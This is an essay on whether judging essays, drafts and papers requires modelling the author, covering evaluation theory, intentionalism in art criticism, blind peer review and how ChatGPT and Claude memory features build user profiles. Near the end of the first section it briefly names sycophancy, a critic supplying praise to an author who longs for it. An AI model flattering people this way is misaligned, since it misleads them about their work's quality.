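# Whether good judgement about human work requires modeling the specific person

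## What a critic judges and what can be known about the author

Teachers grade essays, editors accept or reject articles, and colleagues comment on each other's drafts. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do all of this too. A critic, whether human or AI, can work with or without a person model, which is whatever the critic believes about the individual author's goals, history, skill, traits and beliefs. People disagree about whether a good critic needs one. Some think a work should be judged by what its author was trying to do, so the critic has to find that out. Others think the author is irrelevant or a source of bias. Still others think the critic needs to know what the work is for and who will read it, but doesn't need to consider the author.

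The dispute is much older than computers. It has a new practical side because chatbot companies now keep information about each user between conversations, and that information may affect the comments a user gets on a draft.

### Verdict, advice and delivery

Suppose a statistician writes an essay about a drug trial, and an arithmetic error in it overstates how well the drug did. The essay also includes several pages of correct algebra deriving the statistician's formula for the drug's effect. The essay might be for specialists, who would want to check the formula, or for newspaper readers, most of whom would give up at the first line of algebra.

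A critic can judge how good this essay is or whether its claims are correct. The critic can also advise the statistician on what to change or do next. Both the verdict and the advice need a delivery, which includes tone, order and length. These three things are easy to confuse because one remark often contains them all. "Unfortunately the derivation is far too long, cut it" contains a verdict, a piece of advice and a slightly apologetic delivery. But a critic can be right that the derivation is too long and still be wrong that the statistician should cut it, if moving it to an appendix would do.

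Evaluation theorists separate evaluation from recommendation because recommending can require the critic to know much more. Scriven's (2004) *Key Evaluation Checklist*, written for people who evaluate public programmes and policies, has separate entries for the overall conclusion, recommendations and reporting. Scriven thought small recommendations often "fall out" of the evaluation without extra work. Large ones, such as whether to fund or cut a whole programme, usually need extensive knowledge of the decision makers' situation, a good deal of further work, and a correct theory of how the programme operates. Scriven added that some of that knowledge may be available only to a board of directors or to the decision makers' psychotherapists. In *Predictive Evaluation*, Scriven (2007) argued that evaluation is logically distinct from recommendation, though the two sometimes do and should overlap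 in practice.

Scriven was writing about programmes, but the lesson applies fairly well to essays. The advice "Correct the arithmetic" follows from the critic's verdict on the essay. But whether the statistician should "stop writing for newspapers and turn this into a textbook" depends on their time, ambitions and other options, and a critic could judge the essay perfectly while knowing nothing about any of them. To decide how to deliver the criticism, the critic needs some idea of who will receive it. That may be someone other than the author, such as an editor who asked for a review and may want two blunt lines.

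Critics also blame or praise the author, which is separate from the kinds of judgement described so far. Scriven gave this its own entry too, because it requires knowing what people knew at the time, what resources they had and what excuses they may have. Calling the arithmetic careless, rather than just wrong, is a judgement of the statistician.

### What a critic might know

Designers of software that adapts to its users have had to specify what a model of a person contains. Brusilovsky and Millán (2007), in *User Models for Adaptive Hypermedia and Adaptive Educational Systems*, defined a user model as the information about an individual that lets a system behave differently for different users. They listed five features of the individual that such systems commonly represent (knowledge, interests, goals, background and traits) and treated the context of the user's work separately. A critic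 needs a slightly different division, because some of the facts that matter most are about the piece rather than its maker.

A critic might know the purpose of a piece, such as letting other statisticians check a result or telling the public whether the drug works. A critic might also know what its readers already understand and how long they will keep reading. An editor's commissioning note could supply both, so the critic need never learn the statistician's name. Other facts are about the author, including their past work, with earlier drafts and the comments on them, their skill, and their traits or beliefs, such as sensitivity to criticism or a firm belief that the drug works.

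The purpose of a piece is not completely separate from the person who wrote it. The statistician may hope that the essay will win a regular newspaper column, which may not match the editor's purpose for it. If nobody commissioned the essay, perhaps only the statistician can say what it is for. Still, the critic can find that out by asking one question, and will learn very little else about the statistician from the answer.

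| Comment on the essay | Part of judgement | What the critic has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic is wrong | Verdict | The figures in the essay |
| The derivation is too long | Verdict | Purpose and readers |
| Move the algebra to an appendix | Advice | Purpose, readers and what the outlet prints |
| You made this mistake last time; check your percentages before you submit | Advice | Past work |
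| Ask a journalist to help you explain the result without symbols | Advice | Purpose, readers and skill |
| Mention the error first, or lead up to it gently | Delivery | Traits, and perhaps past work |

The arithmetic is wrong regardless of who wrote the essay or who reads it. How good the derivation is depends on the readers, even when the statistician is the same. Its pages of correct algebra may be the best part of the essay for specialists and are probably the worst part for newspaper readers.

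A model of the person seems most useful for judging skill, but a crude one can mislead. The simplest kind, as Brusilovsky and Millán described it, assigns the person a single level, such as novice or expert. That level is an average, and the same person may be expert at one part of a subject and a beginner at another. A critic who classes a statistician as an expert may wrongly assume that the statistician can also write for the public. Other models record knowledge topic by topic, and a few, called bug models, also represent specific misconceptions. Some tutoring programs use a bug model to tell a misconception from a random slip, such as a typo or a miscalculation.

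A critic of the essay would like to know whether the statistician slipped or misunderstands how to compare two percentages. The verdict on the essay is the same either way, but "fix this line" is enough advice only for a slip, since a misunderstanding will produce the same error in the next essay. One essay will seldom settle which it is, though past work might. This isn't trivial to find out, because bug models are hard to build and few systems have used them outside simple subjects.

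The author's beliefs are a less clear-cut case. If the critic knows that the statistician is convinced the drug works, that may be a reason to check the favourable figures twice. But this conviction is not evidence about whether the calculation is correct, which the critic can check by redoing it.

### Certifying and improving

How much a critic needs to know also depends on what the judgement is for. Scriven drew the standard distinction in 1967, for school curricula. As *Formative assessment* recounts, evaluation can help to improve a curriculum that is still being developed, or it can help administrators decide about the finished one. Bloom, Hastings and Madaus applied the idea to students in 1971. In their version, as Education University of Hong Kong's *Assessment for Learning* gives it, tests at the end of a course serve to grade or certify, while another sort of evaluation is welcome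 to everyone because it helps them improve what they are doing. An editor who accepts the drug-trial essay certifies it, which mainly requires a verdict. A colleague who marks up a draft tries to improve it, which mainly requires advice, but the colleague still has to recognize that the derivation is too long before recommending cuts.

In universities, the same marker usually grades a piece of work and comments on it at the same time. Winstone and Boud (2021), in *The need to disentangle assessment and feedback in higher education*, argued that this makes the comments worse, partly because the two tasks conflict over whether the marker should know who the author is. Many universities require anonymous grading to protect students from unconscious bias. But a marker who doesn't know whose essay it is cannot write that the argument is clearer than last time, or that the student has again ignored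 a point from the previous assignment. Students in one study that Winstone and Boud describe found comments on non-anonymous work more useful for this reason. That is evidence of what students value, which may not be what helps them learn.

Winstone and Boud describe a simple way round the conflict, taken from a 2002 proposal by Whitelegg. The marker grades the work without knowing who wrote it, then learns the author's identity and writes the comments, using a model of the person only for advice.

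How feedback is delivered also matters. Winstone and Boud report that students on an online course system left 42% of comment files unopened when they could see their grade without opening the file, but only 17% when the grade was inside it. Opening a file doesn't mean reading it, but good advice can't help an author who sees the verdict first and stops there.

The word "certifying" can also obscure a switch from judging the work to judging the person. Scriven gave the example of an artist's portfolio. Someone choosing pictures for an exhibition can judge the portfolio as it stands, but someone using it to hire a commercial artist has to predict what that artist will do next. Past work is the best single indicator of that, though it isn't sufficient on its own. A newspaper thinking of hiring the statistician likewise needs a model of the person, because it is judging a person. The dispute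 is about critics who are judging only the essay.

### How an AI system comes to have a person model

A human critic forms a model of the person from acquaintance and reputation. An AI system forms one from text, and the most obvious source is the prompt. A user who pastes in the essay and adds "I teach statistics and this is for a newspaper" has supplied one fact about the author and one about the readers. A profile supplies such facts for every conversation. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, which are standing guidance on what the system should know and how it should respond. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes these from memory, which builds up across conversations and can also draw on the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail.

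According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, ChatGPT began saving notes during conversations in April 2024, mostly in response to strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that builds a picture of the user from past chats without waiting for a request. The 2026 version builds on that process and gives users a readable summary. The summary leaves things out, and OpenAI warns that the list of sources below a reply may not show everything that shaped it, so a statistician who wonders why ChatGPT went easy on the derivation may not be able to find out.

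According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude, the company's model, saves notes by topic as a conversation goes on, can search earlier chats, and keeps a separate memory for each project. By default it stores nothing on subjects such as health, religion and politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who asks for an update to a manager, when Claude already has a note of how the manager likes updates written. That note describes the update's reader rather than its writer. A system can therefore have a memory without much of a person model. For example, a project memory that held only the newspaper's brief and a description of its readership would contain almost nothing about the statistician.

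### What the stored notes contain

In practice, the notes contain a lot about the person. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. Eighty users, mostly in the United States and Europe, had obtained their chat histories under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them; 65 of them had entries. To see who had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget". They found a request in 84 cases (4%) and concluded that ChatGPT had started the other 96%.

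A word search will miss requests in unusual wording, but probably too few to change the overall result. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched the histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for trigger phrases in several languages, allowing for misspellings. They also found that users had not asked for over 95% of the entries. Users could still control their memories by reviewing and deleting them, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) pointed out.

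Dash and colleagues had the model GPT-4o sort the entries by content and checked samples by hand. Personal data in the GDPR's sense appeared in 28% of entries, and 7% held data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. Something psychological appeared in 52%. Among those entries, 73% recorded desires (a category that includes preferences and goals), 16% intentions, 14% emotions, 11% beliefs and 7% knowledge. This is an odd selection for a critic, because it covers what people want much more than what they understand. Knowledge, the category nearest to skill, appears in under 4% of all entries. Facts about a user's job or earlier projects could fall outside these categories, so the entries may be somewhat more useful to a critic than that figure suggests.

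Most entries stay close to what users typed. The paper's headline figure is an 84% overlap in wording between an entry and the user's whole history. That history included earlier memory entries, so one bad entry could make a later one look supported. The overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. GPT-4o, given the full history, rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some ratings were low because GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded.

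In one of the weakly supported entries, ChatGPT stored that a user likes Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands. The guess is harmless and may well be true, but it turns a fact about one request into a fact about a person. Zaman and Hoque saw the same thing with higher stakes, when passing symptoms became lasting diagnostic traits. The statistician's request to shorten one derivation for a newspaper could likewise become a note that the user dislikes technical detail, and the note would still be there when the statistician came back with a paper for specialists. Neither study tested how such notes affect criticism, and both used entries from before the June 2026 version.

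### The question

Whether good judgement requires a model of the person depends on the part of judgement and the kind of fact. The answer could be no for the verdict on the arithmetic and yes for advice about what the statistician should practise next. Even a useful fact may not be required, because a critic who lacks it can often give conditional advice, such as cutting the derivation if the essay is for a newspaper and keeping it if it is for a journal. This works well with two possible readerships, but badly when the critic would need a separate branch for every sort of person who might have written the essay. Knowing more about the author also carries a risk, since a critic who knows that the author longs for praise may start to supply it, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The question is therefore which facts about the person would improve the verdict, the advice or the delivery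 enough to justify that risk, once the critic already knows the purpose and the readers.

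## The view that a work should be judged by what its author was trying to do

It would be odd to fault Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings for not looking like anything in particular, because Pollock wasn't trying to paint likenesses. Some philosophers think critics should always find out what the author was trying to do and judge how well they did it. If they are right, a critic needs to know something about the author even to reach a verdict, before considering what advice to give or how to deliver it.

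### Carroll's argument

The fullest recent defence of this view is Noël Carroll's *On Criticism* (2009). Carroll, a philosopher of art, thought judgement was the main part of a critic's job, and was troubled by a poll in which 75% of art critics called it the least significant. He sees criticism as evaluation backed by reasons, which critics supply by doing things like describing and interpreting the work. *Criticism, in Six Parts*, a blog post on the book, quotes him as saying that analysis supports a verdict by showing how the artist's choices helped the work achieve its goals, or why they failed to.

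Grant (2013), in *The Aims of Art Criticism*, objected that a convincing explanation of why Hamlet procrastinates would be excellent criticism even if the critic never hinted at whether the play is good. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the view, because someone can accept that some criticism contains no verdict and still think that any verdict a critic does give should depend on the author's aims.

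Carroll thinks critics should judge a work by its success value, which is what the artist achieved relative to what they intended, rather than by its reception value, which is what the audience gets from it. Tuna (2016), in *A Kantian Theory of Art Criticism*, describes reception value as the aesthetic pleasure a work gives. A solemn tragedy so clumsy that audiences laugh throughout may have a lot of reception value and almost no success value.

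Carroll's critic usually infers the artist's aim from the kind of work it is. Badman's *On Criticism by Noel Carroll* repeats the book's Pollock example and adds one about comics. A critic should judge a superhero comic as a superhero comic, not as an autobiography, unless there is reason to think its author meant to mix the two. Rain Taxi's *On Criticism (Thinking in Action)* explains that artists probably intend their works to serve the purposes of the categories those works appear to belong to. So in ordinary cases Carroll's critic needs to know the work's purpose but can do without most of a model of the person.

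### Three arguments for intention, and a problem

In *On Criticism*, Carroll gives three arguments for tying a work's meaning and value to what the artist intended. The philosopher Alan Goldman (2009) sets out and answers these arguments in his review of the book.

Carroll first argues that audiences should appreciate the work as it is, not the daydreams it happens to set off. If criticism isn't about what the audience does with the work, it must be about what the artist did, and so about whether the artist did what they meant to. Goldman replies that the work itself rules out the daydreams, because the words on the page or the notes in the score are enough to show that some readings are wrong.

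Carroll also argues that a perfect forgery gives the viewer the same experience as the original but is worth less because it isn't original, so the value must lie in what the artist accomplished. Goldman doubts that the experience stays the same once the viewer learns about the forgery. People can also accomplish things they never intended. Goldman imagines that Beethoven transformed classical composition in the Third Symphony by accident, while absorbed in its melodies and modulations. We would surely still admire the symphony for its influence. The forgery case may show that a critic has to know a work's history, but the artist's intentions are only one part of that history.

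The remaining argument is that artists communicate through their works. When people tell us something, we try to work out what they mean, and we wrong them if we claim they meant something else. Goldman answers that artworks are also public objects, made for people to appreciate. An artist who wants as much appreciation as possible may welcome audiences finding meanings the artist never thought of, which might explain why many artists say little about their intentions.

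This is a good answer for novels and symphonies, but it doesn't apply to most of the work that people show to colleagues or chatbots. The statistician's essay about the drug trial is meant to tell readers something, so a critic who finds a richer meaning that the statistician never had in mind has probably misread it. The argument from communication therefore works better for essays and reports than for the art that Carroll had in view. Even for essays, it only settles what the essay claims, not whether the claim is true or worth publishing in a newspaper.

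Goldman's main objection is that Carroll's two commitments conflict. Carroll says that critics exist to help audiences find what is valuable in a work, but he also limits that value to what the artist intended. A critic who serves the audience has no reason to accept that limit. Henry James called *The Turn of the Screw* just a ghost story, yet readers keep finding other things in it. Other conductors sometimes perform a composer's music better than the composer does. Carroll could reply that unintended value doesn't belong to the work, but the three arguments needed to establish this and don't.

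The same thing happens with drafts. Suppose the statistician explains in a two-sentence aside why the trial compared the drug with a placebo, and this is the clearest thing in the essay. A colleague who asked only whether the essay had carried out its plan could easily miss the best suggestion, which is to build the essay around the aside.

### Letting the author steer

Teachers often defer to the author's aims too, but they do so to help the author write the next draft. Fitting advice to those aims doesn't commit them to any view about what makes the finished work good.

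University writing centers, where students bring drafts to a tutor, are the best-known example. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how American centers began around the 1940s as "labs" or "clinics" that cleaned up papers before students handed them in. About forty years later, many had turned to developing the writer instead, a change that owed a lot to Stephen North's 1984 essay *The Idea of a Writing Center*. Liu and colleagues interviewed ten tutors. Five said they agree with the student on goals for the session, usually at the start. One never gives a student more than four words in a row, because students tend to adopt the tutor's sentences.

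Eight of the ten also make sure the student has understood the assignment, for instance by pointing to the instructions and asking what "ethos" means. So even these tutors don't treat the student's aim as the only standard. An essay that does what the student wanted but ignores the assignment will still get a bad grade.

The choreographer Liz Lerman devised a more formal procedure, the Critical Response Process, in 1990. In *Toward a Process for Critical Response* (1993), she explains that much of the criticism she received seemed to be about the critics' own expectations. She noticed that she did the same, disliking other people's dances mostly because they weren't like hers.

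The process needs a maker, some responders and a facilitator. As Liz Lerman's website now describes it, the responders begin by saying what they found meaningful or striking in the work. The maker then asks questions, and the responders stay on topic when they answer. Next the responders ask questions, which must be neutral, with no hidden opinion. Responders may volunteer opinions only at the end, and they must first name the subject and ask whether the maker wants to hear about it, which the maker can decline.

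The maker's questions largely guide the discussion. They determine what the group discusses first, and ASU News' *Feedback that inspires* (2023) adds that they show the responders the maker's point of view. Lerman wants these questions to be specific, such as "Do you think my arm should be this way or this way?" A general request like "tell me what you think" tends to produce answers that make the maker defensive.

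Neutral questions take more practice. Barnette's *Designing Questions for Crucial Conversations in the Classroom* reproduces examples from a book by Lerman and John Borstel. "Why is the cake so dry?" contains the opinion that the cake is dry. The neutral version asks what texture the baker is aiming for. If the baker wanted something like a biscuit, the complaint was a mistake; otherwise, the baker now has a fair idea of what went wrong. In the same way, a colleague could ask the statistician how long newspaper readers are likely to keep reading the algebra.

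The process can also be too gentle. Symondson's *Report Evaluating the Critical Response Process* follows six opera workshops that used it, and most of the artists felt the responses were too safe. One librettist thought politeness had kept the responders from asking anything tough. The composer Rolf Hind appreciated his overwhelmingly positive session but suspected he was being "artificially confirmed" in his rightness. The director thought the last session was the best, when people could give opinions without asking permission. That group was also smaller and more varied, so the looser rules may not be the reason.

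The director also reported that formulating the artist's questions had helped more than hearing the answers. If that holds generally, a good part of the benefit comes from making authors think about their aims, which can happen before any critic speaks. But all this evidence consists of the impressions of people at six sessions with the same director. Nobody compared operas that went through the process with operas that didn't.

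### Judging authors against their own earlier work

A teacher can also compare a piece with the author's earlier work, which educators call ipsative assessment. By this standard, a runner who comes last but beats a personal best has done well.

In ipsative assessment, the critic judges a work against the author's past work and needn't consider the author's aims. This requires a fuller model of the author than Carroll's view does, because the critic has to know that past work, which anonymous marking hides.

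Suppose the statistician's last newspaper essay had six pages of algebra and this one has three. A colleague should mention the improvement so the statistician knows the cutting is helping, but three pages are still too many for a newspaper. Conversely, a gifted author's weakest essay in years can be the best piece an editor receives that month.

Ipsative assessment, which compares a person's work with their own earlier work, can't replace other standards. To say that an author's new essay is clearer than the old one, a critic needs a standard of clarity, and the author's history doesn't provide one. Ipsative assessment is useful for giving advice and for encouraging beginners, whose work may improve a great deal before it is good by anyone else's standard, but it is of little use to an editor deciding what to print.

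### Two systems that ask for the writer's goals

Two AI writing systems from 2026 ask writers about their aims and use the answers to shape the feedback. Liu and colleagues built one, Writor, and based it on writing-center practice. Writers describe their task, what they want to improve and who is likely to read the draft. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini suggests five goals, and writers choose among them and can add others. Writor then attaches up to five criticisms and three pieces of praise to particular passages of the draft. It is instructed not to supply text that writers could paste in.

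Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers tried Writor and rated its overall helpfulness 3.00 out of 5 on average. They rated its balance of praise and criticism highest (3.84) and its specificity lowest. They generally thought its feedback was better than that of chatbots such as ChatGPT and worse than that of instructors or writing-center tutors, but they were relying on general impressions because they had no feedback from other sources to compare during the review.

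These ratings provide very little evidence about feedback that follows the author's aims. Only eight of the 30 participants brought their own writing and set goals for it. The other 22 used sample essays and cover letters by strangers, with goals that the researchers had picked. In an internal audit of Writor's criticisms, Liu and colleagues found that 96% of the topics it chose matched at least one goal, but a comment can match a goal and still be useless. No students took part, and nobody measured whether any piece of writing got better.

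A reader may not learn much about the author from the goals either. Liu and colleagues' example is to use effective transitions so that the ideas flow smoothly and logically, a goal almost anyone could have for almost any essay.

In *From Intention to Text*, Fan, Davis and Viberg (2026) asked 17 students to rate ten challenges in academic writing. The most stressful were setting goals and dealing with goals that change. Their prototype, WriteFlow, is meant to help with both and works inside Google Docs. The writer talks through a plan, and WriteFlow turns the conversation into a list of goals and later checks the draft against them. The writer can accept, reject or revise the goals along the way.

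Twelve writers with expertise in human–computer interaction tried WriteFlow. Fan and colleagues presented it to them as an autonomous assistant, but a researcher was controlling it in real time and using GPT-4o to produce the replies. Several participants said it helped them clarify vague ideas and that they could change their plans without losing direction. Three found its long evaluations tiring. One of the three doubted that an AI could assess her writing accurately, because her own standards were often higher.

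Fan and colleagues did not evaluate the writing. They chose the topic, a critique of TikTok, and supplied a ready-made paragraph for the part about revising goals, so the participants were hardly pursuing their own aims. They cite earlier research in which specific and suitably challenging goals improved writing. This supports having goals, but a teacher could set them just as well. Both teams collected opinions about feedback, and neither tested whether judging a draft by the writer's own goals leads to better writing than judging it by, say, the assignment.

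### When the aim is the problem

Suppose the statistician mainly wants to make newspaper readers enthusiastic about the drug. The arithmetic error helps, because it overstates how well the drug did. A critic who judged the essay only by this aim would have to count the error as a strength. Carroll's defenders can say that the statistician surely wants the figures to be right as well. That will usually be true, but the arithmetic would be just as wrong if the statistician didn't care.

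Carroll and Goldman disagree about a milder case. Carroll says that critics shouldn't fault Agatha Christie for characters without psychological depth, because she was aiming for clever plots and elegant writing, and mysteries at the time didn't aim for depth. Goldman thinks that once we have read P. D. James's later mysteries, we may well fault Christie for it. Both seem partly right. Christie didn't fail at depth, since she never attempted it, but her novels still lack it, and someone deciding whether to read Christie or James may care about that without caring at all whose fault it is.

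It can also be hard to find out what the author's aim was. Carroll's example of an objective interpretation is that *Animal Farm* is about totalitarianism, but PopMatters' *On Criticism by Noel Carroll* points out that Orwell was so open about this that there was hardly anything to interpret. Other authors say less, and the philosopher Gemma Argüello Manresa objects that artists may not know everything in their minds that lies behind their intentions. Carroll's later position partly allows for this, because it lets the artist's whole "mental stock", including assumptions, determine what a work means, provided the text is consistent with it. But then asking the author may not be enough, and the critic has to infer the aim from a much fuller picture of the person. The critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley rejected the author's intention as a standard in the 1940s partly because of such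 difficulties.

Two of the tutors whom Liu and colleagues interviewed said that students struggle to state their goals, or ask only for grammar corrections. A student who asks for a grammar check on an essay with a broken argument has said what they want from the session, but not what they want the essay to do. Writor's suggested goals are meant to help, but a writer who accepts all five gets feedback on aims that GPT-4.1-mini generated.

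A critic who works only from the author's aim also cannot say that the aim is a bad one. Lerman's process leaves some room for this. A question like "What were you trying to accomplish in the circle section?" may lead a choreographer to realise that the section accomplishes nothing. But a responder who wants to say outright that the whole idea is a mistake has to wait for the last step and get permission. Lerman wrote in 1993 that she had never seen an artist refuse to hear from someone, though an artist who did refuse might well do so over the idea they were most attached to.

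One reply is that a critic can judge both the aim and the execution. A colleague can tell the statistician that the essay will make people enthusiastic about the drug, and that it shouldn't. Tuna proposes a theory of art criticism like this, in which critics use their judgements of a work's success to help judge its aesthetic value. According to Goldman, even Carroll allows critics to compare works that share no aim by their importance to society. Goldman finds that unconvincing, because great symphonies may have very little importance to society. Whichever further standard is right, it doesn't come from the artist's intention.

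So the reply works, but anyone who gives it has given up the claim that the author's aim is the whole standard. A critic who knows the aim knows what the author would count as success, but still needs another standard, such as whether the essay is true or what its readers need, to decide whether that success is worth having.

A critic who judges both also has to decide when to ask about the aim. Scriven thought evaluators of public programmes could do without the official goals altogether. For the opera workshops, Symondson more moderately recommended that responders first react to the piece with no explanation, then hear what the artist intended when the artist chooses. This would suit the drug-trial essay, because newspaper readers won't have the statistician there to explain it. A colleague could read the essay, say what it seemed to be for, and only then ask what the statistician had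 meant it to do.

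## The view that a work should be judged without knowing its author

Many critics would tell the colleague not to ask that last question. They think the essay's quality doesn't depend on what the statistician meant it to do, or on anything else about the statistician.

People who hold this view differ on what the critic should not know. Some literary critics wanted to ignore the author's intention, some evaluators of public programmes avoid learning the official goals, and many journals hide authors' names from reviewers. Reviewers of an anonymous paper usually learn the author's aim from its first page, so a good reason to hide the author's name may not also justify hiding the aim.

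### The intentional fallacy

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, argued that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. By intention they meant the design or plan in the author's mind. They accepted that poems result from such plans, but denied that a poem's cause is the standard for judging it.

Their argument that intention is unavailable is a dilemma. If the poet did what they set out to do, the poem shows what that was, and the critic doesn't need letters or interviews. If the poet failed, the poem is poor evidence of the plan, and the critic has to look elsewhere for an intention that never took effect. For example, if a poem's third stanza isn't terrifying, a letter from the poet explaining that it was supposed to be doesn't change that.

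Taken literally, this doesn't show that intention is unavailable, since the letter in the second case makes it available. In the first case, a successful work may not reveal its author's plan, as with Goldman's imagined Beethoven, who transformed music by accident. Grüttemeier (2022), in *Intentional fallacy and its slipstream*, reports that Wimsatt returned to the phrase in 1968 and explained that he meant there could be no better evidence than the poem, not that documents were in short supply. Grüttemeier finds this circular, because the poem is the best evidence only for someone who has already decided that criticism is about the poem and not the author. That seems right, so the view has to rest mainly on the claim that intention is undesirable as a standard.

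Wimsatt and Beardsley do better here. They compare judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, where we demand only that it work. Lerman would first ask what texture the cook wanted. They also answer the critic Ananda Coomaraswamy, who held that artistic criticism asks only whether artists achieved their intentions, and that whether the work was worth undertaking is a moral question. They reply that by this standard a murder that goes exactly to plan is as much an artistic success as a good poem, which makes the standard of little use for judging poems.

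They make a similar point about revision. A poet may reject a first draft because it failed to express their feelings, or because it expressed them perfectly and the poet disliked them once they were on the page. In the second case, the poet must be using some standard other than how well the draft expresses their feelings. Authors often improve their work by abandoning their original intention, which would be hard to explain if that intention were the standard for judging the work.

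The argument applies less fully to the statistician's essay than to a poem. Wimsatt and Beardsley exempted practical messages, which they thought succeed if and only if we correctly infer the intention behind them. A newspaper essay about a drug is at least partly a practical message. As with Carroll's argument from communication, the author's intention can therefore help settle what the essay claims, but not whether the claim is true.

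### What the critic may do with biography

Wimsatt and Beardsley allowed more biography than their slogan suggests. They distinguished public evidence about a poem, such as grammar, dictionaries and other literature, from private evidence about how or why the poet wrote it, such as a letter revealing which lady it was for. They also described an intermediate kind, evidence about what particular words meant to the author or the author's circle. They accepted moderate use of this evidence because an author's use of a word is part of the word's history.

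Wimsatt and Beardsley use a line by John Donne, "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares", to show the danger of relying on a poet's biography to interpret a poem. A scholar who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy took the line to be about the earth's motion round the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley think it is about an earthquake. In the next line people reckon what the movement "did and meant", which suits an event that is over, and the earth's orbit is too smooth to cause that sort of alarm. Donne was interested in astronomy, but the poem's wording counts against the reading that his interest suggested.

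Wimsatt and Beardsley wrote that "critical inquiries are not settled by consulting the oracle," by which they meant the author. A line about mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "Prufrock" resembles one in Donne, and since Eliot was alive, a critic could have written to ask him whether the echo was deliberate. Wimsatt and Beardsley said that his answer, whatever it was, would have nothing to do with the poem.

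Wimsatt and Beardsley's argument did not cover advice to poets. The poet A. E. Housman described drinking a pint of beer at lunch and then going for a long walk, during which lines of verse would come to him. They thought this was probably excellent advice, but that it belonged to a different art from the public one of evaluating poems. So someone could accept their whole argument about judging poems and still think a poet's mentor should know the poet well.

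### Goal-free evaluation

Scriven proposed something similar for public programmes in 1972. Youker (2024), in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation*, traces the idea to *Consumer Reports*, the American product-testing magazine. Its testers choose criteria and test products against them, without asking manufacturers what they were trying to do. Most programme evaluators at the time measured whether a programme had met its stated objectives, and some later recalled that their colleagues greeted Scriven's suggestion with "stunned disbelief".

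Scriven wanted evaluators to find out what a programme does without any cue about its goals. An evaluator who knows that a summer school is meant to raise reading scores will measure reading scores, and may never notice that the pupils have come to hate reading. In Scriven's version of this approach, the evaluator compares the effects with the needs of the people affected instead of with the programme's goals.

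Goal-free evaluators avoid learning a programme's goals by using a screener, who handles communication between them and the programme. *Who Needs Goals?* (Youker, Zielinski and colleagues, 2016) describes how six graduate students used this method to evaluate a one-day course that taught summer-camp counsellors to feed, dress and move campers with disabilities. Their instructor acted as the screener and removed anything that mentioned goals. The students had a list of documents likely to contain goals and a log for recording leaks. They watched the training, visited the camp afterwards and interviewed the staff, looking for effects they could reasonably attribute to the course and deciding whether each was good, bad or neutral.

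Seven other students, assigned at random from the same class, evaluated the same course against its goals. The 30 trainers who had run the course then rated both reports from −3 to +3 on 25 scales, such as useless to useful. The goal-free report averaged 2.00 and the goal-based report 1.91, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. In a discussion a week later, 14 of the 26 trainers who attended preferred the goal-based report and nine preferred the goal-free one. One trainer had written that the goal-based report better reflected "how and where we are to improve our trainings", and another complained that the goal-free team had concentrated on minor details. Those who liked the goal-free report valued its unexpected observations, such as how flexibly the trainers had handled a problem involving a gait belt, a strap for supporting someone who is walking.

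The two teams reached such similar conclusions that one trainer wondered whether evaluators need to know the goals at all. But the goals of a course on feeding and dressing people are easy to guess by watching it, so this was an easy case for evaluators who didn't know them. The teams also shared an instructor and most of their methods. Youker and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies, both doctoral dissertations, and report that these too found no significant difference in usefulness. But people can find a report useful even when its verdict is wrong.

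Goal-free evaluation has stayed rare. In *What, How, and Why?*, Youker (2019) compared 12 well-documented examples, 11 of which supplemented a goal-based evaluation. Only half used a screener or another form of blinding, and in five the evaluators just ignored the goals. In the 2024 essay, Youker suggests that the strict screening puts evaluators off and most of them treat the idea as a reminder to set better goals. Ernest House, who may have been the first to try the method, wrote that evaluators don't appreciate the "warmth and security" of a list of goals until they have to work without one.

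Youker now thinks that ignoring the goals is more practical than hiding them, and closer to what product testers do. Sometimes evaluators have to work without knowing the goals. In 2005 anonymous donors offered to send graduates of the public schools in Kalamazoo, Michigan, to college at the donors' expense, and refused to say publicly what they hoped to achieve.

### What a famous name does to reviewers

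There is better evidence for hiding names. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper by two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had a Nobel prize and about 54,000 citations, while Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42 citations. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some received an invitation that named no author, and then a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. These reviewers submitted 313 reports.

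| Author shown on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Nobody | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Smith's name also raised the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. The editor already knew who Smith was and had asked the reviewers about the paper, so they should not have relied on his name, even if nobody can check everything in a paper and a Nobel laureate's work is more likely to be sound.

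The results for Inoua support blinding less strongly. Huber and colleagues sent other researchers an invitation that named the author, and those who agreed to review Inoua's paper were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. After adjusting for this, they found that Inoua would still have done somewhat better under full anonymity, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage remained large.

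The experiment used one paper with one pair of authors. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that such controlled experiments are few, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* made a larger but less controlled comparison of 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences. After allowing for a conference's size, age and reputation, it found that newcomers had a smaller share of the articles where reviewers could see authors' names.

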